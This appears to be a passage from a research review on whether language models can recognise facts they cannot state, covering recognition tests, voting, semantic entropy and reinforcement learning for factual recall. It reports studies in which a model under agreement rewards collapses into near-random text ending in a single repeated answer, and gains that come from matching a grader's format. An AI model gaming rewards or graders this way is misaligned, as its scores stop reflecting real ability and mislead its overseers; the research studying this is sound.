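The test for these regimes in commercial models used three kinds of facts from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them. The closing value of the S&P 500 share index gets the most coverage, NBA basketball scores get less, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers get very little. For each fact, a model had to produce the answer, accept the true one and reject a false one. The false answers were close to the truth. Index values were off by at most 2%, basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five main lottery numbers were wrong.

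GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash went through the regimes in the expected order. They did better on recent events than on old ones. They reached the third regime earliest for share prices and never fully reached it for lottery numbers. The researchers couldn't see the training data, so they inferred the amount of exposure from how much people write about each subject.

NBA games from around 2013 are a good example of the middle regime. GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Suppose two fans disagree about a score, one of them is right, and each asks the model to check their version. If its two judgements are independent, the model will accept only the true score in about 70% of cases, only the false score in about 2%, both in about 10% and neither in about 18%. Checking both scores is much more useful than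 asking the model for the score, but one of the fans has to supply the right score first.

Recognising the right answer here may require less precise knowledge than producing it. A model that remembers only roughly how many points each team scored can reject a score that is off by ten points, but it can't state the exact one. The same problem applies to the index values. So a fact in the middle regime may be like Bils's birthday when the model has stored only the year.

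In the same study, Davidson and colleagues also looked for the multi-verse state in commercial models, using the Billboard Hot 100, a song chart that changes every week. They asked the models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week, when it had actually held that rank in a nearby week. The odds of a model correctly rejecting such a claim were about 40% lower than for a claim about a random song from the top ten, and the confusion was greatest for songs one week off. This could be an old answer surviving an update, as the researchers suggest, or the models may just know roughly when the song held that rank.

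### Correcting for chance and for a habit of saying yes

A model that judges statements by coin flip will be right about half the time, but it will almost never guess a basketball score. Comparing the raw percentages therefore exaggerates the gap between recognising answers and producing them. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a model would get by always giving the more common verdict, which is 50% when half of the proposed answers are wrong and 90% when a tenth are. But with half the answers wrong, the corrected score can't exceed 50%, so it still isn't comparable with a production score, which can reach 100%.

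A different correction puts both on the same scale. Suppose a model recognises a share s of the facts and guesses on the rest, saying yes with probability b whether the statement is true or false. It then accepts s + (1 − s)b of the true statements and rejects s + (1 − s)(1 − b) of the false ones. These add up to 1 + s, so

s = share of true statements accepted + share of false statements rejected − 1

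The probability b drops out, so the formula corrects for a habit of saying yes as well as for chance. The table applies it to the average results for share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, with the models set to low reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Right answer produced | True answer accepted | False answer rejected | Recognised (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 46 |
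| GPT-5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 54 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 | 34 |

After the correction, the average gap almost disappears. For GPT-5.4, it shrinks from the reported 28 points to one. You would expect this if the models could produce nearly every fact they recognised and guessed on the rest, so these averages are poor evidence for a large store of facts that models recognise but can't produce.

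The averages hide some variation. For the basketball games from around 2013, s is 68% and GPT-5.4 produced 50% of the scores, a gap of 18 points. Recognition must therefore have fallen below production on some other questions, possibly because a model that can state the exact closing value of the index may still accept a value that is very slightly wrong. Chance can't explain the main result with invented facts either, since the models recognised those facts well above chance when they could produce almost none.

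A tendency to say yes is still a problem when using a model as a judge. GPT-5.4 accepted 36% of the false answers. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning level of GPT-5.4 mini from low to medium, the share of true answers it accepted rose from 71% to 91%, but the share of false ones also rose, from 46% to 57%. More reasoning hardly changed how many right answers any of the models produced. The experiments described earlier found large benefits from thinking, but they compared it with no thinking at all. A closing price or a lottery draw also has few related facts that a model could write down first to help it remember.

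### Why filtering didn't help on Natural Questions

Song and colleagues had already looked for a factual gap in 2024 and found almost none. Each model answered every question 128 times, judged each answer as correct or incorrect, and kept the ones it rated highest. They measured the gap as the accuracy of the answers it kept minus the accuracy of all its answers.

On 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, filtering changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.8 percentage points across all 14 models, so it gave no useful improvement and sometimes made the answers worse. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from about 9% to 26%, although most smaller models gained nothing. Song and colleagues conclude that models can't improve on factual questions by checking their own work.

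Davidson and colleagues reply that the models may have seen these facts often enough to reach the third regime, where the gap has closed. This explanation is weak on its own because the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the questions correctly and the smallest 6.5%, so most of the facts can't have been in the third regime. Those facts could have been in the first regime, where there is nothing to recognise, but then facts in the middle regime must have been rare or the filter must have missed them.

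The filter may well have missed some. Song and colleagues' models judged their own answers, which is harder than judging someone else's, and did so quickly, with no written reasoning. The same method lowered accuracy for some medium-sized models even in mathematics. Filtering also can't help when none of the 128 answers to a question is right, which is likely to be common in the middle regime.

This also explains how Kadavath and colleagues could get good results with nearly the same kind of judgement. They discarded low-rated answers across a set of questions, so accuracy could rise just because P(True) was lower on hard questions. Song and colleagues compared answers to the same question, which requires the model to tell the right name from the wrong ones.

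### What pressure can do with a fact the model only recognises

In the first regime, a demand for an exact answer can only produce guesses, and in the third the model can usually answer without it. In the middle regime, the demand forces the model to answer without giving it any way to use its better judgement, so the answer will often be wrong.

When a model refuses to answer, a recognition test could help predict whether pressing it would produce correct answers. The commercial model GPT-5.4 nano refused most questions about the less-covered subjects but never refused to judge an answer. Its judgements were no better than chance, so there is no sign that it refused questions it could have answered, and pressing it would probably have produced only errors. Pressing is more promising when a model refuses to answer but judges answers well.

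Training a model on its own judgements would use its ability to recognise right answers, which simply demanding an answer does not. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes one such method, Self-Alignment for Factuality. The model rates the factual accuracy of its own responses, and training uses these ratings as a reward.

How well this works depends on how often the model produces the right answer to begin with. Suppose a model judges its own answers as well as GPT-5.4 judged the basketball scores, accepting 80% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones. If a share p of its answers to a question are right, the share of accepted answers that are right is

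0.8p / (0.8p + 0.12(1 − p))

When p is 50%, about 87% of the rewarded answers are right, so the reward mostly strengthens right answers. With the same judge, that share falls to 43% when p is 10% and to only 12% when p is 2%, so most of the rewarded answers are false. The real figures are likely to be worse, because models tend to be too confident in their own answers. Self-judgement should therefore help most with facts a model already produces fairly often, and it could do harm with facts the model almost never produces.

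Song and colleagues saw a similar problem when they repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers to mathematics problems. The models stopped improving after two or three rounds, and by then they were less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts, apparently because they had settled on wrong answers that they judged to be correct. This didn't happen in a separate test that used the true answers as the filter. Davidson and colleagues didn't test any form of training on self-judgement, so nobody has yet shown that such training can move invented facts from the middle regime to the third.

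There is also a theoretical reason why better judgement might not lead to better answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, study models that score an answer by how much training has changed its probability:

reward = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

Here β is a fixed positive number. Self-Alignment for Factuality uses direct preference optimization, a training method based on this kind of score. Razin and colleagues prove that a model that scores answers this way can score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ even if the total probability of right answers has grown by a factor of no more than e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7. A right answer that used to come up once in a million attempts could still come up less than three times in a million, even though the model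 now scores it above every wrong answer.

A proof shows that a model can get better at judging answers without getting better at producing them, and an experiment with a small model confirmed this. The model learned to judge whether a route through a network visited every point once and returned to the start. It ranked 99.3% of new pairs of routes correctly but never produced a correct route. The task was computational, but the proof applies to any question with right and wrong answers, including questions about birthdays. In practice, training may improve both judgement and production. To find out whether training has brought out a fact, researchers therefore have to ask for the answer itself, because a model could score better on true-or-false questions and still be no more likely to give Bils's birthday.

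## Does agreement among repeated answers separate knowledge from guessing?

A model that has stored Mark Bils's birthday should give the same date every time, while a model that is guessing should give different ones. Asking a question repeatedly is therefore a simple way to test whether a specific answer comes from stored knowledge, without a probe or a reference answer. The test detects guessing fairly well, but it fails when a model keeps giving the same false answer. Choosing the most frequent answer also corrects few errors about single facts.

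### Voting and semantic entropy

Self-consistency means sampling several answers to a question, grouping those with the same meaning, and choosing the largest group. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced it for reasoning problems in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reason through each problem 40 times, and counted only the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Answers shared by more of the samples were also more likely to be right, so the level of agreement gave a measure of confidence.

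Numbers are easy to group, but sentences are harder. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, treat two answers as the same if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. They then measure how widely the answers spread across meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple version based on counts:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

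Here pₖ is the share of samples in group k. H is zero when all the samples agree and rises as they spread across groups. Using ten samples per question, Farquhar and colleagues predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe of hidden states.

Researchers still use both methods, often as baselines for newer ones. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes a form of voting that gives more weight to confident samples and does at least as well as ordinary voting with fewer samples. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on trivia questions. Semantic entropy had a ranking score of 77 out of 100, compared with 81 for a rival measure based on sampling and 60 for the model's stated confidence.

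### Three sets of ten answers

The table shows three invented cases with ten samples each. All the dates are in 1958.

| Case | Ten answers | Largest share | Semantic entropy | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bils's birthday, partly recalled | December 1 four times, six other dates once each | 40% | 1.75 | Right |
| Bils's birthday, guessed | Ten different dates | 10% | 2.30 | No winner |
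| Capital of Australia, confused with its largest city | "Sydney" nine times, "Canberra" once | 90% | 0.33 | Wrong |

When the model partly recalls the birthday, a single sample has only a 40% chance of being right, but the correct date wins the vote without a majority because the wrong answers are scattered and no wrong date comes up as often. When the model guesses, its answers are also scattered, which suggests that it doesn't know the birthday.

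For the capital of Australia, voting does worse than a single sample, which has a 10% chance of being right. The vote picks "Sydney" and would almost certainly still pick it with a thousand samples. The entropy is also lowest in this case, so the wrong answer looks the most reliable of the three. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors that change from sample to sample, not errors a model has learned from false statements in its training data.

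### How often a repeated answer is wrong

Checking for agreement can filter out many factual errors, even in a strong model. In the earlier test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 abstained when its two answers to a SimpleQA question were inconsistent. The answers it still gave were right about 75% of the time, up from 53%, but about a quarter were wrong even though the model had given them twice.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 extra samples. They compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors may therefore make up a growing share of errors as models improve. The study sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes repetition more likely,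 so the errors might repeat less often at a higher temperature.

On trivia, semantic entropy separated varying errors from right answers with an AUC above 0.9, but for repeated errors the AUC was only 0.44 to 0.52. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, since an error counts as repeated only if all the samples agree. Probes trained on the same kind of question still separated repeated errors from right answers with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.86, compared with 0.91 to 0.96 for varying errors. Hidden states therefore often contain some sign that a repeated answer is false, although this doesn't show that they contain the right one.

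The failure rate can be much higher on multiple-choice questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples, including answers to graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the samples from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, agreed on an answer, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. But samples can easily agree when there are only four options, and some of the agreement came from a tendency to pick certain positions in the list. This kind of agreement is less likely on open questions about names and dates.

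Reasoning before answering can also make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. So when a model uses reasoning to help recall a fact, agreement among its answers is weaker evidence that it knows the fact than agreement without reasoning.

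A second model can catch some repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B had repeated an error. Ding found more overlap among smaller GPT and Claude models, which chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict. The multiple-choice format may explain part of the difference, but a common misconception can also mislead several models.

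### Why voting helps more in mathematics

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The model has to say how far he rode between the stops. Greedy decoding gave 40. One sample subtracted 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25. Different correct methods lead to the same number, while mistakes can lead to many. A model that hasn't stored Bils's birthday can't work it out by reasoning like this.

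Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured how agreement relates to accuracy in base models, which have had only pretraining, by sampling 50 answers per question. On factual questions, the share of samples that gave the most common answer roughly matched that answer's chance of being right, so an answer given in 40% of samples was right about 40% of the time. When the models wrote out their reasoning on GSM8K math problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when only a small share of samples gave it.

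They attribute the match on factual questions to pretraining. If answers the model gave 70% of the time were right only 60% of the time, the model could predict its training text better by making those answers less probable, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. Training with preferences or rewards has no such effect, and the assistants in the study were often overconfident. So when an assistant gives the same answer 90% of the time, the chance that it is right may be much lower than 90%.

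Voting also adds little for single facts because greedy decoding usually gives the most frequent short answer. It can miss that answer when the answer can begin in several ways, as in the earlier example of Saint Basil's Cathedral. Grouping answers by meaning could correct this error, but such clear cases are uncommon. In *Inside-Out*, choosing the most probable whole answer gained about one percentage point, and Yang and colleagues also found only small gains from voting.

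Wang and colleagues reported a larger gain on HotpotQA, where closed-book accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.8%. But many HotpotQA questions require a model to combine two facts, so they involve some reasoning as well as recall.

### Agreement as a training reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used agreement to train a model without reference answers. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution earns 1 if its final answer matches the most frequent one and 0 otherwise. The method depends on a generator-verifier gap, which the study defines as

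accuracy of the answer chosen from n samples > accuracy of a single sample

Here the answer is chosen by vote. In the invented examples, the gap is positive for the partly recalled birthday (100% versus 40%) and negative for the capital of Australia (0% versus 10%).

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems it had not seen. Its peak accuracy was about double the original model's. On two of the training sets, the method did about as well as training with the true answers. On the third, a larger and harder set called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which earned the full reward because identical answers always agree.

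Three changes helped prevent the collapse:

- stopping early, based on accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers;
- taking the votes from the original model instead of the one in training;
- training only on the easiest third of the problems.

Votes from the original model worked about as well as constantly updated votes, which suggests that the original model's answers already contained most of the useful information. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to the way training on one problem changes the answers to others, and finds that larger training sets make the collapse worse.

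He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that such training converges on the answer that was most frequent at the start, provided that this answer stays in the lead and each update makes it more probable. If its probability is p, fully optimising for one fixed vote changes it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, Bils's correct birthday rises from 0.40 to 0.64 in one round. "Sydney" rises from 0.90 to 0.96, and "Canberra" falls from 0.10 to 0.04. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction.

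He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident answers. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Training on six other problems still led the model to solve two problems it had not trained on, even though the rewarded answers were mostly wrong. These gains may come from better reasoning habits, which can carry over from one problem to another in a way that isolated facts, such as a person's birthday, do not.

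Both studies used mathematics, but their results suggest that for single facts, a reward for agreement would mostly make a model give its most common answer more often. A fact that appears in 40% of samples could come to appear in nearly all of them, but a vote would give the same answer without any training. The reward would also make agreement useless as a test of knowledge, because after enough training the correct birthday and the wrong answer "Sydney" would both appear in nearly every sample.

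### Reading a hidden word from another model

Agreement among repeated answers can be informative even when voting does not improve accuracy. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studied activation oracles, which are models that read another model's hidden states and describe them in words. The model being read had learned to give hints about one of 20 secret words without writing it. The oracle received that model's hidden states but none of its text, and had to name the word.

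The researchers tested four oracles on 6,000 cases each. Taking the most frequent of 20 sampled answers changed accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and it stayed between about 22% and 43%. But the share of samples that agreed separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.89. The oracles' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, had an AUC of 0.40 to 0.53, no better than chance, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time.

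For free-text answers, agreement was also the most reliably calibrated of the methods tested, though not the best for every oracle. The best sampling temperature varied from 1.0 to 2.0, and five secret words with known answers were enough to choose it. Reading hidden states is a different task from recalling a fact, but the result supports measuring confidence by counting repeated answers instead of asking a model how sure it is.

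In the study, when none of the 20 samples contained the secret word, no vote among them could have recovered it. Yet scoring all 20 candidate words directly still found it about one time in four, compared with one in 20 by chance. As with the recognition tests, the oracle had information that its answers did not show.

### Which details to keep

How much the samples agree depends on how specific the answers are. In both invented sets of birthdays, the dates differ but all ten are in 1958. Semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' method, can treat a difference in detail as disagreement. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The method put these in separate groups, because the date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the date, and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely error.

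*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes a one-way test for long answers that avoids the problem. It scores each claim by how strongly the other samples imply it. When the model partly recalls Bils's birthday, all ten samples support "born in 1958", but only four support "born on December 1, 1958".

Which version to keep depends on the penalty for an error. Suppose, as before, that a correct date earns 1 point, a correct year earns 0.4 and an error loses λ. If these shares match the chances of being right, the date earns 0.4 − 0.6λ on average and the year earns 0.4, so any penalty favours the year. If nine of the ten samples gave the same date, that date would earn 0.9 − 0.1λ on average and be the better answer until λ reached 5.

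Pressing a model for specific answers makes this test possible. Ten replies of "1958" agree but don't show whether the model has stored the day. A system could instead require the full date in every sample, then give the user only the details that enough samples share. Yona and colleagues combine sampled answers in much the same way.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar check on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. They split the biographies into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer each question three more times. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

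A model that answers January 1 whenever it doesn't know a birthday will look consistent even though it is guessing, so researchers should also ask about invented people and see how often the same date appears. A common misconception would still pass this check. Agreement is better for deciding which details to remove than for proving that the rest are true, and important details still need checking against an outside source.

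## Does rewarding exact correct answers surface stored facts?

Rewarding agreement strengthens whatever answer a model already gives most often, while rewarding correct answers can also strengthen a rare one if the model sometimes samples it. Yang and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average across three sets of factual questions, even though none of the training questions asked for the tested facts. Part of this gain probably comes from answers that better fit the grader's format. Much of the rest looks like better recall of stored facts, although the experiment can't show whether asking for specific answers caused the improvement.

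### A reward of one or nothing

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The prompt asked for a single entity, stated as concisely as possible, and the models wrote no reasoning. Each model sampled five answers per training question, and a larger model, Qwen 2.5 72B, compared each answer with the reference answer and scored it 1 or 0. The training sets contained 2,000 to 10,000 questions, and the models went through them eight times.

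The researchers also removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, even in different words. This took out about 9% of the test questions from Natural Questions and 5% from TriviaQA. The table shows the percentage of the remaining questions that each model answered correctly before and after training.

| Questions | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
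| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The gains were not limited to small models. On Natural Questions, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters improved from 34.6% to 49.6%.

Other methods helped much less than rewarding exact correct answers. On the first three datasets, fine-tuning on the reference answers raised accuracy by an average of 2.7 points, and repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers raised it by 4.3. Direct preference optimization, which here trained a model to prefer the reference answer to its own most common wrong answer, raised it by only one point. Voting hardly helped, even with 64 samples. Step-by-step reasoning helped more than voting, but unevenly and less than the reward.

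SimpleQA is the exception. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models answered its questions correctly too rarely to earn many rewards. That can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the other datasets earned plenty of rewards and still improved little on SimpleQA. More likely, these small models have stored few of its facts. This fits the retrieval view, in which rewards can only bring out facts a model already stores.

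### How one correct answer in eight changes a model

If a model samples eight answers to a question and all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. When each answer has a 0.1 chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. When each has only a 0.001 chance, it is 0.8%.

When one of the eight answers is right, as in the earlier birthday example, it scores 0.875 above the group's average and each wrong answer scores 0.125 below it. Yang and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.33. The right answer gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If seven of the eight were right, each right answer would get only about +0.4, so a rare success has about seven times as much influence as each success on an easy question.

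Training then makes the right answer more probable, which makes the next success more likely. If its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the chance that a group of eight samples contains it rises from 0.8% to 7.7%. Rare successes also add up over a large training set. If each of 10,000 questions had a 0.001 chance of a right answer per sample, eight passes over the data with groups of five would produce about 400 groups with a success.

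This explains how a model learns the answers to its training questions, but the model is never rewarded on the test questions, so something more general must carry over. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika et al., 2026) shows how that can happen in a simple puzzle game. A key usually opens a chest, but if it keeps failing, the player should switch to another tool. In 138 of 210 training runs, the model learned to switch for none of the nine obstacles. In 53 it learned to switch for all nine, and in only 19 for some of them. In one run, the model never tried the right alternative on one of the obstacles, yet its probability of choosing that tool rose by 93 percentage points.

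In the game, the models learned a general rule, which was to try the other tool. Nobody knows what the equivalent is for factual questions. It could be a better way of retrieving facts, or just a better idea of what kind of answer the grader accepts.

### Which wrong answers training repaired

Yang and colleagues looked at questions from Natural Questions that the models got wrong with greedy decoding before training. They had also sampled 128 answers to each question at that stage and counted how many were right.

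| Right answers in 128 samples | Questions answered correctly after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The more often a model already produced the right answer, the more likely training was to repair the error. The retrieval view predicts this, but the last row is probably the least interesting because repairing those errors takes little new recall. If more than half of a model's samples were right, its greedy answer must have failed for a minor reason. The right answer may have been split between several wordings, or the grader may have rejected the form of the greedy answer.

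The first row is more surprising. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had stored some of these facts but almost never stated them. Some models may instead have kept giving answers that were too coarse. A model that answered "1958" all 128 times would score zero if the reference were "December 1, 1958". If it gave the full date after training, pressure for specificity would have worked as the retrieval view predicts. Reading the answers in this group would show how often that happened.

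The changes in pass@k also fit the retrieval view. After training, one or two samples did as well as 16 or 32 had done before. The gap narrowed as more samples were taken, and with 256 the untrained models could usually produce the answers that training had brought out. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reviews work showing that in mathematics the untrained model can even overtake the trained one at large k. Training therefore seems mostly to make models more likely to give answers they could already produce, though some of the right answers among 256 samples will have been lucky guesses.

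The researchers trained separate models on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions to find out which helped most. The hard questions, which the original model had never answered correctly in 128 samples, made up about 18% of the full training set. Training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from the full set. Medium questions, which the original model had answered correctly 3 to 64 times, produced 70%, and easy ones 31%. Training on hard and medium questions together produced the full gain.

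These percentages come from separate runs and add up to far more than 100, which suggests that the model learns much the same thing from hard and medium questions. The 83% is therefore not the hard questions' share of the normal gain. The hard set may also contain many questions where the model's usual answer had the wrong form or level of detail. If so, training on them would be especially good at teaching the model what kind of answer the grader accepts.

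### Rewarding answers that follow some reasoning

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on about 40,000 TriviaQA questions. The model made eight attempts at each question and could reason before answering. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference exactly and 0.5 if it only contained the reference. A response lost 0.1 if it left out the required answer tags.

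The results were scored by exact match and extracted recall. Exact match requires the reply to have the same text as the reference, apart from minor differences. For extracted recall, another model first picks a single answer out of the reply, and that answer only has to contain the reference.

| Questions | Exact match (%) | Extracted recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 → 63.6 | 60.1 → 70.0 |
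| Natural Questions | 6.0 → 18.2 | 30.7 → 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 → 17.0 | 25.5 → 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 → 3.3 | 3.5 → 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27 points but recall by only 10, so almost two-thirds of the apparent gain came from putting answers in the expected form. Even the 10 points may include some memorised answers, because Ma and Hewitt describe no check for facts that appear in both the training and test questions. The other datasets are probably a cleaner test. Recall rose by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, 2.1 on HotpotQA and 0.6 on SimpleQA, though the SimpleQA gain could be chance.

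After training, the model's reasoning grew from an average of 94 tokens to 107 but did not clearly improve. In one case, it did seem to retrieve more. When asked which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam, the untrained model answered South Africa. The trained model listed Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia as possibilities, then recalled that a Manuel Moreno Torres plant stands on the Grijalva River in Chiapas, and answered Mexico.

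In another case, training shortened the model's reasoning. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the untrained model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model immediately answered Rudyard Kipling. Ma and Hewitt comment that the trained model sometimes seems just to guess more accurately. *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, Columbia University's summary of their work, suggests that in such cases the model may have correctly recognised that it needs no more reasoning. That is plausible here, because Kipling is famous and the model has almost certainly stored information about him.

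When a model reasons before answering, rewarding only the final answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models this way. On TriviaQA, 27–46% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim. They took false claims from attempts that ended in a correct answer and turned them into multiple-choice questions.

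After the models earned a reward for an attempt, they chose the false claim in its reasoning about 4 points more often. Retracting the claim later in the reasoning made little difference. The rate barely changed for false claims from questions outside the training set. TriviaQA performance improved by only 3.2% on average. A reward can therefore help a model recall one fact while teaching it several false ones, though Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by having their models answer without reasoning.

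### Finding a fact through a hierarchy

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* proposes that the reward teaches models how to retrieve facts they already store. For example, a model that can't directly recall what medical code 57.95 means (replacing a urinary catheter) may reach the meaning by recalling chapter 11 of the code list, then the group 57.0–57.99, and then the code itself.

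On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54% when it answered directly, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 78%. When a prompt told both models to work through the hierarchy, DeepSeek-V3 scored 72% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 79%. DeepSeek-V3 apparently already stored much of the knowledge it had seemed to lack, and a better prompt brought it out. But the prompt gave the models a procedure to follow and did not just demand a more specific answer.

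This explanation works less well for simple questions like the ones Yang and colleagues used. In a test with patent codes, DeepSeek-R1 traced long paths through the hierarchy better than DeepSeek-V3, but it was worse on the shortest ones. The test had only 20 questions at each length, so the pattern is uncertain.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 also differ in more than one stage of training. The study therefore included a controlled experiment with Qwen3 8B, which used PopQA questions that the model had failed three times in a row:

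- The 731 training questions were about facts the model had probably never seen. In a large public collection of text, the subject and the answer never appeared close together.
- The 208 test questions were about facts it had probably seen often. The subject and the answer appeared together more than 100 times.

The training questions covered directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, while the test questions covered other relations, such as composers, parents and capitals. Reinforcement learning recovered the 10.1% of test facts mentioned earlier, or 21 questions, while fine-tuning on the reference answers recovered only two.

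If the model hadn't seen the training facts, most of its rewarded answers must have been guesses. Training on these answers still helped it answer questions about other facts, so it must have learned something general. It may have learned to write more before answering, which fine-tuning on short answers would not teach. The reward also counted a reply as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it, so the model could earn the reward by naming several candidates. If the researchers graded the test the same way, some of the 21 successes may not be clear answers.

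The study's explanation of why reinforcement learning works differs from that of Yang and colleagues, who credit both fresh samples and the penalty on wrong answers. In the controlled experiment, fine-tuning the model only on its own correct answers recovered 9.6% of the test facts, almost as many as reinforcement learning, when the model produced new answers for every batch. With one fixed set of answers, fine-tuning recovered 2.4%. Yang and colleagues refreshed the answers only once per pass through the data, which may explain why the same method did worse for them.

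### Did the facts improve, or only the form?

Changes in answer format can account for most of an apparent gain. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Before training, the models often wrote answers such as "The correct answer is B". After training, they more often put the letter in a box, where common grading programs look for it. When Lyu used one program that could read both formats, 82% of the gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics disappeared. Almost none of the gain disappeared for a larger pair trained with a different method.

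The experiment by Yang and colleagues is less exposed to this problem, because their grader was a language model that could accept different wordings. The grader also doesn't seem to have been lenient. When people checked 200 graded answers, it had accepted none of the 80 they considered wrong.

The grader rejected some correct answers, but did so less often after training. In samples of 100 answers, it wrongly rejected 11 before training and five after. Accuracy in the samples rose from 45% to 59% by the grader's count and from 56% to 64% by the human count. So about six of the 14 points gained by the grader's count came from correct answers that had become easier for it to accept. This is only a rough estimate because the samples are small.

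*Learning on the Job* (2025) gives a way to estimate how much of a gain is real. It divides accuracy before training by the share of answers that had an acceptable form, and subtracts the result from accuracy after training:

real gain ≥ accuracy after − (accuracy before / share with acceptable form before)

In the human check, the grader accepted about 80% of the correct answers given before training. If the same was true for Llama on Natural Questions, its real accuracy was at most about 37.5% before training, and at least 9 of the 16 points it gained were real.

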